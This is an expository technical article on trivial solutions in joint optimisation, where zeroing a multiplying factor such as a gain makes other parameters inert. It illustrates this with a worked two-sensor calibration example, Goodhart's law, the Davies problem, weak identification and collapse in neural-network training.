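# Trivial solutions in joint optimisation: when an optimiser meets its metric by zeroing a factor

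## Objectives, free parameters and a worked example

Optimisation is the search for values of adjustable quantities, called parameters, that make a chosen number as small or as large as possible. That number is the objective, or metric, and the optimiser is the procedure that carries out the search, almost always a computer program. For example, when fitting a straight line to a scatter of points, the parameters are the line's slope and its height at the left-hand edge, and the objective is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. Training a neural network follows the same scheme but can involve billions of parameters.

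The equation 3x = 2y has informative solutions, in which x and y are in the ratio 2 to 3, and a trivial solution, x = y = 0, which would satisfy the equation whatever the two coefficients were. In optimisation, a trivial solution is a setting of the parameters that gives the objective its best possible value without achieving what the objective was meant to measure. This often happens when one parameter multiplies everything the objective measures. An optimiser can then set that parameter to zero, which removes every error from the score along with everything else.

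Most optimisers that handle many parameters use the gradient. This is a list of rates, one for each parameter, showing how fast the objective rises or falls when that parameter changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent lowers the objective by moving every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it, recomputing the gradient, and repeating until the objective stops improving. The calculation uses only the objective and its gradient, so anything the designers intended but did not write into the objective has no influence on any step.

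Joint optimisation means adjusting two or more sets of quantities together against one objective. Engineers use it when they know neither set in advance. *Convex Optimization Approaches for Blind Sensor Calibration using Sparsity* (Bilen, Puy and colleagues, 2013) considers sensors that each multiply what they measure by an unknown factor, and addresses how to recover both the factors and the measured signals from the readings alone. Each reading is a product of two unknowns, so halving all the factors and doubling all the signals leaves the readings unchanged. Designers usually want the optimiser to meet the objective by adjusting one particular quantity, which is the intended degree of freedom. The other quantities may be in the model because the physics requires them, or because somebody thought they might help.

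What designers want is often hard to measure, so they optimise a proxy that is easier to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the goal as a function that assigns a number to every state of a system, and the proxy as a second function of the same kind. Whoever steers the system doesn't know enough to compute the goal, so they can act only on the proxy. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn might use their test scores as a proxy.

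The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest link with national income. By 1975 many of these links had broken down, most severely for the targeted measures. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that this prompted his half-joking remark, at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), who was writing about the audit of British universities. It closely follows a sentence in Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996). Later writers have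 split the law into several varieties, and Manheim and Garrabrant list four.

### Two sensors that ought to agree

Sensor calibration provides an example small enough to work through by hand. A sensor's gain is the factor by which it multiplies the quantity it measures, and its offset is a constant it adds. *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks* (2018) uses "drift" to mean an offset that changes over time.

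A sensor's gain and offset shift after it leaves the factory. Ma and Xiao (2026), in *RASC*, studied a working grid of 16 × 16 temperature sensors with a factory accuracy of 0.1 °C. In a steady scene, where the temperature should have varied smoothly across the grid, the readings spread over 0.569 °C, about five times what the specification allowed. Heat from soldering, mechanical stress, humidity and uneven cooling at the edges had altered each sensor differently. The engineers had no true temperatures to check the readings against, but they knew that neighbouring sensors should read nearly the same. Calibration without a reference is called blind calibration, and agreement between sensors is the obvious objective for it.

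The worked example reduces this to two sensors and two parameters. The true signal is 1, 2 and 3 at temperatures t = 0, 1 and 2 (the units do not matter). Sensor A reads the signal exactly. Sensor B's drift grows with temperature, so it reads the signal plus 0.5t, which gives 1, 2.5 and 4.

Calibration then does two things. It subtracts a drift correction, bt, from the reading of sensor B, and afterwards it multiplies the readings of both sensors by a gain, g. Writing s for the true signal, the calibrated readings are:

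- sensor A: g × s
- sensor B: g × (s + 0.5t − bt)

The designers want the optimiser to find sensor B's drift, so b is the parameter they intend it to adjust. The example also includes a gain, g, because real calibration routines have one. In a real network each sensor would have its own gain, but here the two share one to keep the arithmetic short. Both sensors already respond to the signal at the right strength, so g = 1 would work.

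For an objective the designers take the mean squared disagreement, D. At each temperature they subtract one calibrated reading from the other, square the difference, and average the three squares. The term g × s appears in both readings and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a difference of g(0.5 − b)t. Its square is g²(0.5 − b)²t². Over the three temperatures t² takes the values 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 5/3, and therefore

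D = (5/3) g² (0.5 − b)².

Before tuning, g = 1 and b = 0. The sensors then differ by 0, 0.5 and 1, so the mean squared difference is (0 + 0.25 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.417, which matches the formula.

### Two ways to a perfect score

D is an average of squares and cannot fall below zero, so zero is a perfect score. The formula is a product, so it equals zero only when one of its factors is zero, which requires b = 0.5 or g = 0.

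With b = 0.5 the correction cancels the drift exactly. Both sensors read g, 2g and 3g, which is the true signal when g = 1. The designers intended this solution, but D is zero at b = 0.5 for every value of g, so agreement alone does not determine the scale of the readings. Ma and Xiao describe a similar freedom in their grid. Unless a few sensors keep a known calibration, rescaling and shifting all the sensors in the same way turns one consistent set of gains and offsets into another.

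With g = 0 both sensors read zero at every temperature. They agree perfectly, and they would agree just as perfectly if b were 0.5, or 7, or minus 40, because the calibration multiplies the corrected reading of sensor B by zero whatever the correction was. The gain has become a zeroed factor, and b is now an inert parameter, one whose value can change without changing the output or the score. Arrival at a solution of this sort is a collapse. (The word has a different sense in Goodhart's sentence, where the thing that collapses is a statistical relationship.)

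| g | b | Sensor A, calibrated | Sensor B, calibrated | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2.5, 4 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the row with g = 0.1, the drift is uncorrected, so at the highest temperature sensor B still reads a third more than sensor A, as it did at the start. The score is a hundred times better because D measures disagreement in absolute terms, and the smaller g shrinks both readings.

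On a graph with g on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the perfect scores form two lines, a horizontal one at b = 0.5 and a vertical one at g = 0. Where they cross, b is correct, but this doesn't help because both sensors read zero. Which line an optimiser reaches depends on where it starts and how it moves.

### What the score leaves out

The designers wanted two readings that agree with each other and still track the signal. D measures only the agreement, because subtracting one calibrated reading from the other cancelled the signal. The formula for D would be exactly the same if the true signal had been 100, −7 and 0 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

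Tracking can be measured by the mean squared difference between a sensor's calibrated reading and the true signal. For sensor A, this is (14/3)(g − 1)², where 14/3 is the mean of 1, 4 and 9. Before tuning, at g = 1, sensor A had no error and sensor B had a mean squared error of 0.417. At g = 0, both have an error of 4.67. Tuning has improved the score from 0.417 to perfect while making sensor B's error about eleven times larger and turning sensor A from exact to useless. The designers settled for D because nobody can compute the tracking error in the field, where the true signal is what the sensors are meant to find.

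D is a reasonable proxy while g stays at 1, because sensor A then reads the truth and the disagreement between the sensors is exactly sensor B's error. If the optimiser could adjust only b, D would be an ideal objective. But the optimiser can also adjust g, and changing g can lower D in a way unrelated to drift.

Published calibration methods use objectives of this type. In *Distributed Blind Calibration via Output Synchronization in Lossy Sensor Networks*, Stanković, Stanković and Johansson (2013) give every sensor its own correcting gain and offset, aiming for an overall gain close to one and an overall offset close to zero after correction. Each sensor starts with a correcting gain of 1 and an offset of 0 and takes gradient steps to reduce a weighted sum of its mean squared differences from its neighbours. That sum does not include the aim of a gain close to one. If every correcting gain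 were zero and every offset the same, all the sensors would report the same constant and the sum would be zero, its minimum. The gradient steps do not necessarily lead to this solution. Stanković and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the sensors settle on a common gain and a common offset, whose values depend on the starting point, the signal and the network, among other things.

The zero solution is more obvious in other formulations. Bilen and colleagues made their equations easier to solve by working with the inverse of each gain. They point out that the rewritten equations hold when all the inverse gains and all the signals are zero, which the original equations did not allow. Tancev, in an online walk-through of calibrating a sensor network, observes that the estimated gains will all be zero unless the analyst adds a constraint.

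The same problem arises well beyond sensors. When zero, or something that acts like it, multiplies the quantity that the objective measures, a parameter that somebody wanted to tune stops affecting the objective. The multiplier may not look like a gain. In *Building Rome with Convex Optimization* (2025), which is about estimating camera positions from images, it is a scale attached to each camera's view, and with imperfect data the best-scoring solution tends to place every camera except the first at a single point. In other cases, the multiplier is the weight on a penalty or the amount of output that a program submits for checking.

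## What makes a parameter inert

When the gain in the two-sensor example reaches zero, the drift correction stops mattering. The same can happen in any model of the form a·h(x; b), where x is the input, h is a function that depends on a parameter b, and a is a number that multiplies the result. In the calibrated reading of sensor B, a is the gain g and b is the drift correction. The derivative of the output with respect to b, meaning the rate at which the output changes as b changes, is

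∂(a·h)/∂b = a · ∂h/∂b.

When a = 0, this is zero for every input and every value of b, so no amount of data can help determine b.

A parameter is inert at a given solution if, with every other parameter held fixed, it can take any value in its range without changing the model's output on the inputs in question. Any score computed from that output also stays the same.

A zero derivative at a single value of b is not enough to make b inert. At the intended solution of the two-sensor example, g = 1 and b = 0.5, the derivative of the disagreement D with respect to b is also zero, because D is at its minimum. But moving b to 0.6 changes sensor B's readings and raises D to about 0.017. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2023) gives a subtler case. Suppose that readings scatter around a mean of θ³. The curve θ³ is flat at θ = 0, so the Fisher information, a standard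 measure of how much the data reveal about a parameter near a given value, is zero there. But every θ gives a different mean, so enough data will determine θ.

A constant score doesn't make a parameter inert either. When b = 0.5, D is zero for every gain, so the gain is a flat direction of the objective, meaning that changing it doesn't change the score. But the gain is not inert, because changing it still changes both sensors' readings.

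### Inert at one solution, or unidentifiable everywhere

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values lead to different predictions, so data can in principle determine it. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes global identifiability, where no other parameter values give the same predictions, from local identifiability, where no nearby values do.

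Whether a parameter is inert depends on the solution. The drift correction b is inert at g = 0 and identifiable at g = 1. A parameter can also be unidentifiable at every solution, often because of the data. If the engineers had read both sensors only at t = 0, the correction bt would have been zero in every reading, and b would have had no effect at any gain. Readings at other temperatures would fix that, but no readings could make b identifiable at g = 0.

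Duan and colleagues prove a result that involves both kinds of failure. They model whether an error-prone health record will list a patient as having a disease. The model has an intercept and a slope, which link the true disease status to some characteristic of the patient, and two error rates for the records. With one characteristic, and with records that are better than chance, the parameters are globally identifiable if and only if the characteristic takes at least four distinct values and the slope is not zero. A more varied group of patients can provide the four values, but if the slope is zero, the parameters are not globally identifiable for any group.

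This example also shows that "unidentifiable" is a broader term than "inert". At a zero slope, the model predicts the same probability for every patient, and that one number cannot determine the intercept and the two error rates. These three parameters are unidentifiable because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. None of them is inert, though, because changing any one of them alone would generally change the probability.

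### The Davies problem

Statisticians encountered inert parameters when testing whether an effect exists. Brazzale and Mameli illustrate this with a regression that allows for a jump. The average of Y is constant until X passes some threshold, then shifts by a fixed amount. The size of the jump corresponds to a, and its location corresponds to b. The null hypothesis, which is the one being tested, is that there is no jump. If it is true, the location has no meaning, and every location gives the same predictions.

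The usual test uses the likelihood ratio statistic, which compares how well models with and without a jump fit the data. By a theorem of Wilks from 1938, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples when the null hypothesis is true. Analysts use that distribution to decide when a value is too large to blame on chance. The standard proof approximates the quality of fit by a quadratic around the one true set of parameter values. Without a jump, every location is equally true, so there is no single true set and the approximation fails.

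The fitting procedure tries every possible location and keeps the one where the noise looks most like a jump. If an analyst ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. Tests at neighbouring locations overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. The correct limiting distribution is usually that of the highest point of a random curve over all possible values of the inert parameter, and analysts often have to simulate it.

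Robert Davies studied such tests in papers of 1977 and 1987, and they are now known as the Davies problem. In *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) he extended the results to linear models with an unknown amount of noise. A nuisance parameter is one that the analyst has to deal with but isn't asking about, such as the location of the jump. The "alternative" is the hypothesis that the effect exists. Hill (2018), in *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter*, traces the difficulty back at least to Chernoff and Zacks in 1964, and writes the standard example as

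y = β′x + γ·h(λ, x) + ε,

in which λ is unidentified if γ = 0. This is the form a·h(x; b) with an ordinary regression and a noise term added. Hill notes that it covers neural networks and models that switch between regimes.

The problem can go unnoticed in routine work. Van Oest and Franses (2015) argue in *The Davies Problem* that it affects the usual test of whether a slope varies between groups in a hierarchical model, which is often used for data on groups such as schools or shops.

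One remedy is to pick the nuisance parameter at random, which makes real effects harder to detect. Another is to take the average or the maximum of the test statistic over all the parameter's values, which generally requires simulation. Hill proposes running the test at every value and rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level if more than 5% of the values lead to a rejection.

However, Duan and colleagues prove that the chi-squared limit still holds in their model when the null hypothesis sets every slope to zero, even though the other parameters are then unidentifiable.

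### Coefficients that are close to zero

A coefficient can cause trouble even when it is only close to zero. Andrews and Cheng (2012), in *Estimation and Inference With Weak, Semi‐Strong, and Strong Identification*, treat parameters that are unidentified in one part of the parameter space and only weakly identified near it. *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (2025) summarises their central assumption: when a certain set of coefficients equals zero, the objective does not involve the weakly identified parameters. Those parameters are then inert in the sense defined above.

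When a is close to zero, noise makes b hard to estimate. Suppose an analyst knows a and makes n observations of a·h(x; b) plus noise. The typical error in the estimate of b is roughly σ/(a·r·√n), where σ is the size of the noise and r is the typical size of ∂h/∂b. If a is 100 times smaller, the error is 100 times larger, and the analyst needs 10,000 times as many observations to compensate.

To study this in large samples, statisticians let the coefficient shrink as n grows. Real coefficients do not behave in this way. The device keeps the coefficient small relative to the noise, which would otherwise become negligible as the data accumulated. *Weak Identification with Bounds in a Class of Minimum Distance Models* (2020) classifies cases by how fast the coefficient shrinks compared with 1/√n. With σ and r both set to 1, the formula gives these errors for b:

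| Coefficient a | Identification | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1/n^(1/4) | semi-strong | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 1/√n | weak | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*A Generalized Argmax Theorem with Applications* (2022) defines identification as semi-strong when the estimate approaches the true value more slowly than usual, and as weak when it never approaches that value. *Weak Identification in Discrete Choice Models* (2020) describes the weak case as one where the objective stays nearly flat even as the amount of data grows without limit.

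Whether a parameter is nearly inert therefore depends on what its effect is compared with. In the regression, that is noise, which a does not multiply. In the two-sensor example, the gain multiplies the whole reading, including any noise, so a small gain does not make the drift harder to distinguish from noise. A small gain can still leave b undetermined if the optimiser stops once the score is good enough. At g = 0.001, every b between 0 and 1 gives a D below 0.0000005, so an optimiser that stops when D falls below one millionth would accept any of them.

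Andrews and Cheng's framework has limits. *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* points out that in some economic models identification can fail in several directions, not only because one set of coefficients approaches zero. Alegre and Escanciano (2023), in *Robust Minimum Distance Inference in Structural Models*, note that the framework requires the analyst to know beforehand which parameters are identifiable. Their method does not need this knowledge, and also covers objectives that still depend on an unidentified parameter, as happens when parameters compensate for each other.

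### Zero weights in neural networks

A simple neural network is a sum of terms of the form a·h(x; b), one for each hidden unit. Each unit multiplies the inputs x by its incoming weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is h(x; b), where b stands for the incoming weights and bias. The network then multiplies this result by the unit's outgoing weight, a, and adds up the terms.

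*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) gives the derivatives for a network with one hidden layer. The derivative of the error with respect to a hidden unit's incoming weights has the unit's outgoing weight as a factor. If the outgoing weight is zero, the unit does not affect the output, and its incoming weights and bias can take any values. In a network with 100 inputs, setting one outgoing weight to zero makes 101 parameters inert, namely the unit's 100 incoming weights and its bias.

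In the reverse case, where a unit's incoming weights are zero, its output no longer depends on the input, but its bias may still produce a constant. The outgoing weight multiplies that constant, and the network can offset any change in that weight by adjusting its overall constant. The outgoing weight is therefore unidentifiable, but it is inert only if the unit's output is zero.

A parameter can be inert even when no weight is zero. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive total input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the total is negative for every example in the data, the unit always outputs zero and its outgoing weights are inert. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that the incoming weights can then also change without effect, until they change enough to reactivate the unit. It classes this as a local, data-dependent degeneracy, unlike symmetries that hold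 for all parameter values. New data could also reactivate the unit, which is why the definition of inertness refers to the inputs in question.

The statistical consequences match those of the Davies problem. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain that, at such points, estimates do not follow the usual bell curve even with unlimited data. Standard criteria for choosing between models, such as AIC and BIC, also fail.

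Some evidence suggests that these points also slow training. Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, trained 100 networks of 30 layers on the same set of images, varying only the random starting weights and the random selection of examples at each step, and compared the ten that learned best with the ten that learned worst. Units in the worst networks had smaller incoming weights on average, which put them closer to the point where a unit drops out. Those units were also more similar to one another, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of units dropping out.

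An intervention by Orhan and Pitkow gives stronger support. They gave each unit a random target for its bias, which made units more distinct and, when the targets were positive on average, less likely to fall silent. Training accuracy improved, whereas an ordinary penalty that pulled the biases towards zero did not help. But the intervention changes both how distinct units are and how often they fall silent, and Orhan and Pitkow say that other factors affect training too. Wei and colleagues (2008) had earlier traced slow learning in a network with two hidden units mainly to the units becoming too similar.

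### Hard cases for the definition

A parameter can be inert because the effect it describes is absent. If the data contain no jump, a good fit will set the jump's size close to zero, or exactly zero if the analyst adopts the model without a jump. The jump's location is then inert, although nothing has gone wrong. The definition includes this case because it depends only on what the parameter does.

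**An intended sparse solution.** Designers often want most weights to be zero or close to it, because a network with fewer active parts needs less computation and can be easier to understand. *Micro-Batch Training with Batch-Channel Normalization and Weight Standardization* (2019) notes that weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, already encourages this. It therefore treats constantly inactive units, rather than zero weights, as the sign of a fault. Even an inactive unit may be one that the designers are willing to lose. Weight decay also pulls inert weights towards zero, so they can end up with definite values that the data did not influence.

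In the equations of Bilen and colleagues, multiplying the sensor factors by a nonzero constant and dividing the signals by it leaves the readings unchanged, because the readings depend only on their products. Similarly, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. *Inferring Inference* (Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate case, in which a method for reading computations out of neural recordings can recover two sets of quantities only up to a joint transformation of both.

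Neither factor is inert in a scale exchange, since changing one alone changes the product. This is true even when one factor is tiny. If the output is a × b, with a = 0.001 and b = 6,000, its derivative with respect to b is only 0.001, but a 1% change in b still changes the output by 1%. On a graph of a against b, the settings with a given nonzero product form a curve that never touches either axis. If the product is zero, the settings lie on the axes themselves, where one factor is zero and the other is inert because it can take any value without changing the product.

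**A parameter frozen near its correct value.** Whether a parameter is inert depends on the effect that changing it would have, not on whether the optimiser changed it. Suppose the engineers start the two-sensor search at b = 0.5, perhaps from an earlier calibration, and the optimiser sets g to zero. The final report will list the correct drift, but only because the search started there, and b is as inert as it would be at 7. If the engineers instead hold b at 0.5 and g ends at 1, b is not inert, even though it hasn't moved, because changing it would spoil the agreement.

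Economists face a similar question when they calibrate a model, fixing some parameters in advance and estimating the rest. Alegre and Escanciano test whether the fixed values are valid by adjusting the other parameters to fit the data as closely as possible and measuring the remaining mismatch. They count a value as valid if the test does not reject it. If the fixed parameter were inert, however, the mismatch would be the same at every value, and so would the test result. Passing the test therefore supports a value only if some other values would have failed.

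### Correct and unintended zeros

The algebra is the same for correct and unintended zeros. A zero is correct if the designers, knowing all the facts, would want the factor to be zero. It is unintended if they needed the factor to stay away from zero so that the optimiser would have to adjust something else.

Checking how well the zero would have fit other data gives more information. Suppose half the points in the jump regression lie at 0 and half at 2. The best model without a jump predicts 1 everywhere and has a mean squared error of 1, while a model with a jump has an error of 0. A zero coefficient therefore fits badly when there is a real jump, so a zero that fits well is evidence that there is no jump. In the two-sensor example, g = 0 gives a perfect score whether the drift is 0.5t, 50t or zero, so it is not evidence about the drift.

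Even this comparison does not settle whether a zero is correct, because that depends on what people want. If the engineers cared only that two public displays never contradict each other, and were content for both to read zero, then g = 0 would be a good answer and the inert drift correction would not matter. Conversely, a sparse fit might set a sensor's weight to zero because the sensor adds nothing to the predictions, but that zero would be unintended if the engineers needed the sensor as a backup. In both examples, the objective and the data could be the same whatever the engineers wanted, so no calculation based on them alone can tell a correct zero from an unintended one.

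## Why optimisers end at the zero

The two-sensor example has an intended solution at b = 0.5 and a collapsed one at g = 0. Both get a perfect score of 0, so the score alone doesn't determine which one an optimiser reaches. Sometimes it depends on the starting point. In other problems, a small extra term in the objective makes the collapsed solution the best one, the optimiser can get stuck at a collapsed solution that scores badly because the gradient vanishes there, or randomness in training pulls the parameters towards collapse.

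### Ties that the starting point breaks

Write e = 0.5 − b for the drift that remains uncorrected. The disagreement is then D = (5/3)g²e², in which g and e play identical roles. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the parameters follow a smooth path. If τ is the time for which the search has run, the two quantities change at the rates

dg/dτ = −(10/3) g e² and de/dτ = −(10/3) g² e.

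Multiplying the first rate by 2g gives the rate of change of g², and multiplying the second by 2e gives that of e². Both equal −(20/3)g²e². The two squares fall at the same rate, so gradient flow conserves their difference, g² − e².

The search ends when D reaches zero, which happens when either g or e does. Since g² and e² decrease by the same amount, the smaller one reaches zero first. If the search starts at g = 1 and b = 0, e starts at 0.5 and the difference g² − e² stays at 0.75. The drift error e falls to zero, and the gain g ends at √0.75, or about 0.866. If the search starts at g = 0.3 and b = 0, the difference is −0.16, so the gain falls to zero and e ends at 0.4, with b = 0.1.

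| Start g | Start b | g² − e² | Final g | Final b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.332 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.5 |

A larger drift makes collapse more likely. If sensor B drifted by 1.5t instead of 0.5t, the start g = 1, b = 0 would end at g = 0 and b ≈ 0.38. The choice of units can also cause collapse. If the engineers store the drift correction in thousandths, its correct value is 500, so the error starts at 500 while the gain starts at 1. Gradient flow then reduces the gain to zero while the stored correction moves only from 0 to 0.001. The physical problem is the same, but a one-unit change in the correction now has a much smaller effect on D, which changes the gradient.

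*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves a similar law for neural networks with linear or ReLU units, among others. For each hidden unit, gradient flow preserves the difference between the sum of the squared incoming weights and the sum of the squared outgoing weights. If the incoming sum starts out larger, the outgoing weights can all reach zero while the incoming weights do not, and the incoming weights then have no effect on the network's output. If the two sums start out equal, neither set of weights can reach zero without the other. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a more general law from a symmetry of the loss, which stays the same when one factor undoes a change in its neighbour.

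Real optimisers take finite steps, so they follow the conservation law only approximately. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses two factors whose product should equal 1. Each step multiplies the difference of their squares by 1 − η²r², where η is the step size and r is the remaining error in the product. The same algebra holds for a target of 0, and in the two-sensor example the multiplier is 1 − (10ηge/3)². With η = 0.1, the search from g = 1 and b = 0 ends at a gain of about 0.845 instead of the 0.866 given by the law.

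A large step can reverse the outcome. With η = 0.7, the first step from the same start carries b past its target to 1.17 and cuts the gain to 0.42. The drift error is now larger than the gain, and the search ends at g = 0 and b ≈ 0.90. Moderate steps seem to do little damage in practice. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) reports that the conserved quantity changed little relative to the size of the weights in runs of ordinary gradient descent on two-layer networks with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

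### Small costs that tip the balance

A tie between two perfect scores is fragile. Suppose the designers add a penalty λg² to discourage large gains, where λ is a small positive number. The objective becomes

g² × ((5/3)e² + λ).

The bracket is always positive, so the loss reaches its minimum only when g = 0, whatever the value of b. The solution at g = 0.866 and b = 0.5 now has a loss of 0.75λ, which gradient descent reduces by shrinking the gain. With λ = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the gain halves about every 3,500 steps. Engineers who stop the search early will see a working calibration, but both sensors will eventually read zero if it keeps running.

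Noise in the readings can act as an unintended penalty on the gain. The gain multiplies noise too, so if each sensor adds independent noise with variance v, the expected disagreement is g²((5/3)e² + 2v). This is the penalised objective with λ = 2v. With noisy sensors, the intended solution therefore has a higher expected disagreement than zero gain.

In ordinary fitting, a zero makes the fit worse, so a penalty has to outweigh that loss. The simplest case has one target, y, and two factors, a and b, whose product should match it. (Here b is just a factor, not the drift correction.) With weight decay, the objective is

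½(y − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

Write p for the product ab. Many pairs of factors give the same p, and the cheapest pair follows from the fact that (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative. Expanding the square gives a² + b² ≥ 2|p|, with equality when the factors have the same size. The least possible cost of a product p is therefore

½(y − p)² + λ|p|.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) uses this argument to show that penalising the squares of the factors of a regression's coefficients is equivalent to the lasso, a standard method that penalises the coefficients' absolute values.

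When y is positive, the slope of the cost for positive p is p − y + λ. If y is greater than λ, the slope is zero at p = y − λ, which is the minimum. If y is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every positive p, so any move away from zero raises the cost and the minimum is at p = 0. Negative targets behave the same way with the signs reversed. This rule is known as soft-thresholding. *Asymptotically Efficient Data-adaptive Penalized Shrinkage Estimation with Application to Causal Inference* (2025) describes it as shifting a value towards zero by λ, or setting it to exactly zero if it is already within λ of zero.

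With λ = 1, a target of 1.5 gives a product of 0.5. The total cost is 1, against 1.125 for a product of zero. A target of 0.8 gives a product of exactly zero, at a cost of 0.32, whereas a perfect fit would cost 0.8. Both factors are then zero, and changing either one alone has no effect on the output. (Probabilistic PCA, a latent-variable model, has a comparable threshold.)

The threshold exists because the penalty applies to the factors rather than their product. A penalty of (λ/2)p² on the product would give p = y/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 for the first target, 0.4 for the second, and zero only when the target is zero. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) makes the same point about the attention layers of language models, which multiply pairs of weight matrices. Weight decay on the separate matrices favours a product of low rank, meaning one that maps some directions to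 zero. A designer who splits one weight into a product of two for convenience can therefore introduce exact zeros without changing what the model can represent.

### Stationary points that score badly

Gradient descent can also stop at a zero that is worse than other solutions. *Re-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracking hand movements from muscle signals, gives a small example in an appendix. The input V is −1 or 1 with equal probability. An encoder multiplies it by θ, a decoder multiplies the result by w, and the output wθV should reproduce V. The loss is half the squared error for errors of up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that.

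At w = θ = 1, the output is always right and the average loss is zero. At w = θ = 0, the output is always 0, every error has size 1 and the average loss is ½. The derivative with respect to each parameter has the other parameter as a factor, so when w and θ are both zero, both derivatives are zero and gradient descent does not move, even though a perfect solution exists.

This point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If w and θ both move to 0.1, the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.49, and gradient descent then carries them further away. If one moves to 0.1 and the other to −0.1, the loss rises and gradient flow returns both to zero. A search ends at the saddle only if it starts on the line w = −θ. A random start almost never falls on that line, but a start close to the saddle can cause a long delay. Yang and colleagues also prove that a collapsed representation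 cannot bring their reconstruction loss below a certain bound. They point out that this result is about the objective's values and does not guarantee that training will escape from a collapsed point.

Weight decay can turn such a saddle into a local minimum. With two factors, this happens when λ exceeds the target y, and zero is then also the best solution of the penalised problem. With three factors, it happens for any positive λ. The smallest penalty for three factors with product p is (3/2)λ|p|^(2/3), which rises infinitely steeply at zero, while the fitting error falls only at a rate of y. For example, with y = 1.5 and λ = 0.1, the total loss is 1.125 at zero and about 0.2 at a perfect fit, but every small move away from zero increases it. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) gives the corresponding penalty for any number of factors. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li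 and Meng, 2022) likewise finds that weight decay can create bad minima at zero in linear networks with more than one hidden layer, but not in those with one.

A ReLU unit can get stuck at zero without any penalty. Hofmann considers a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight and a target output of 1. If a step makes the incoming weight negative, the unit outputs zero, both gradients vanish and the error stops changing. Small disturbances, which free a search from a saddle, do not help here because the gradient is zero for every negative value of the incoming weight. Hofmann shows that if the two weights start equal and positive, and small enough that the first step does not make them negative, the unit never gets stuck at step sizes up to about 1.6. In simulations with larger steps, it usually got stuck eventually.

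### Noise that draws parameters to zero

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, and near a zeroed factor the noise often shrinks in proportion to the parameters. Such noise tends to push the parameters toward zero. Suppose each step multiplies a parameter by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average over many runs stays constant because a few runs reach very large values, but one step of each kind leaves the parameter at 0.75 of its starting value. After 50 steps of each kind, it is less than a millionth of that value.

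*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on this effect. It defines an invariant set as a set of parameter values that stochastic gradient descent never leaves once it has entered, whatever the batches or the step size. If a hidden unit outputs zero when its total input is zero, one such set contains all the parameter values for which the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are zero. Whether noise draws the parameters into the set depends on how the noise compares with the curvature of the loss.

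In the simplest case, the loss is ¼(θ² − μ)², which is lowest at θ = √μ and θ = −√μ and has a local peak at zero. If noise of size ζθ is added and ζ² exceeds 2μ, θ collapses to zero, even though every nearby value has a lower loss. A single unit trained on noisy labels also collapses when the step size times the noise variance is large enough relative to the strength of the relationship between inputs and labels. If that relationship is weak, noise can therefore zero the unit even though its inputs help predict the labels.

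Chen and colleagues then trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, at different step sizes. They counted a unit as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and treated nearly identical units as one. Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent units. The theory also predicts more collapse with smaller batches, which are noisier, but the effect of batch size was mixed. The count combines vanished units with duplicates, and the clearest pattern in the results is large clusters of duplicates. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a pull towards simpler networks than of a pull towards zero in particular.

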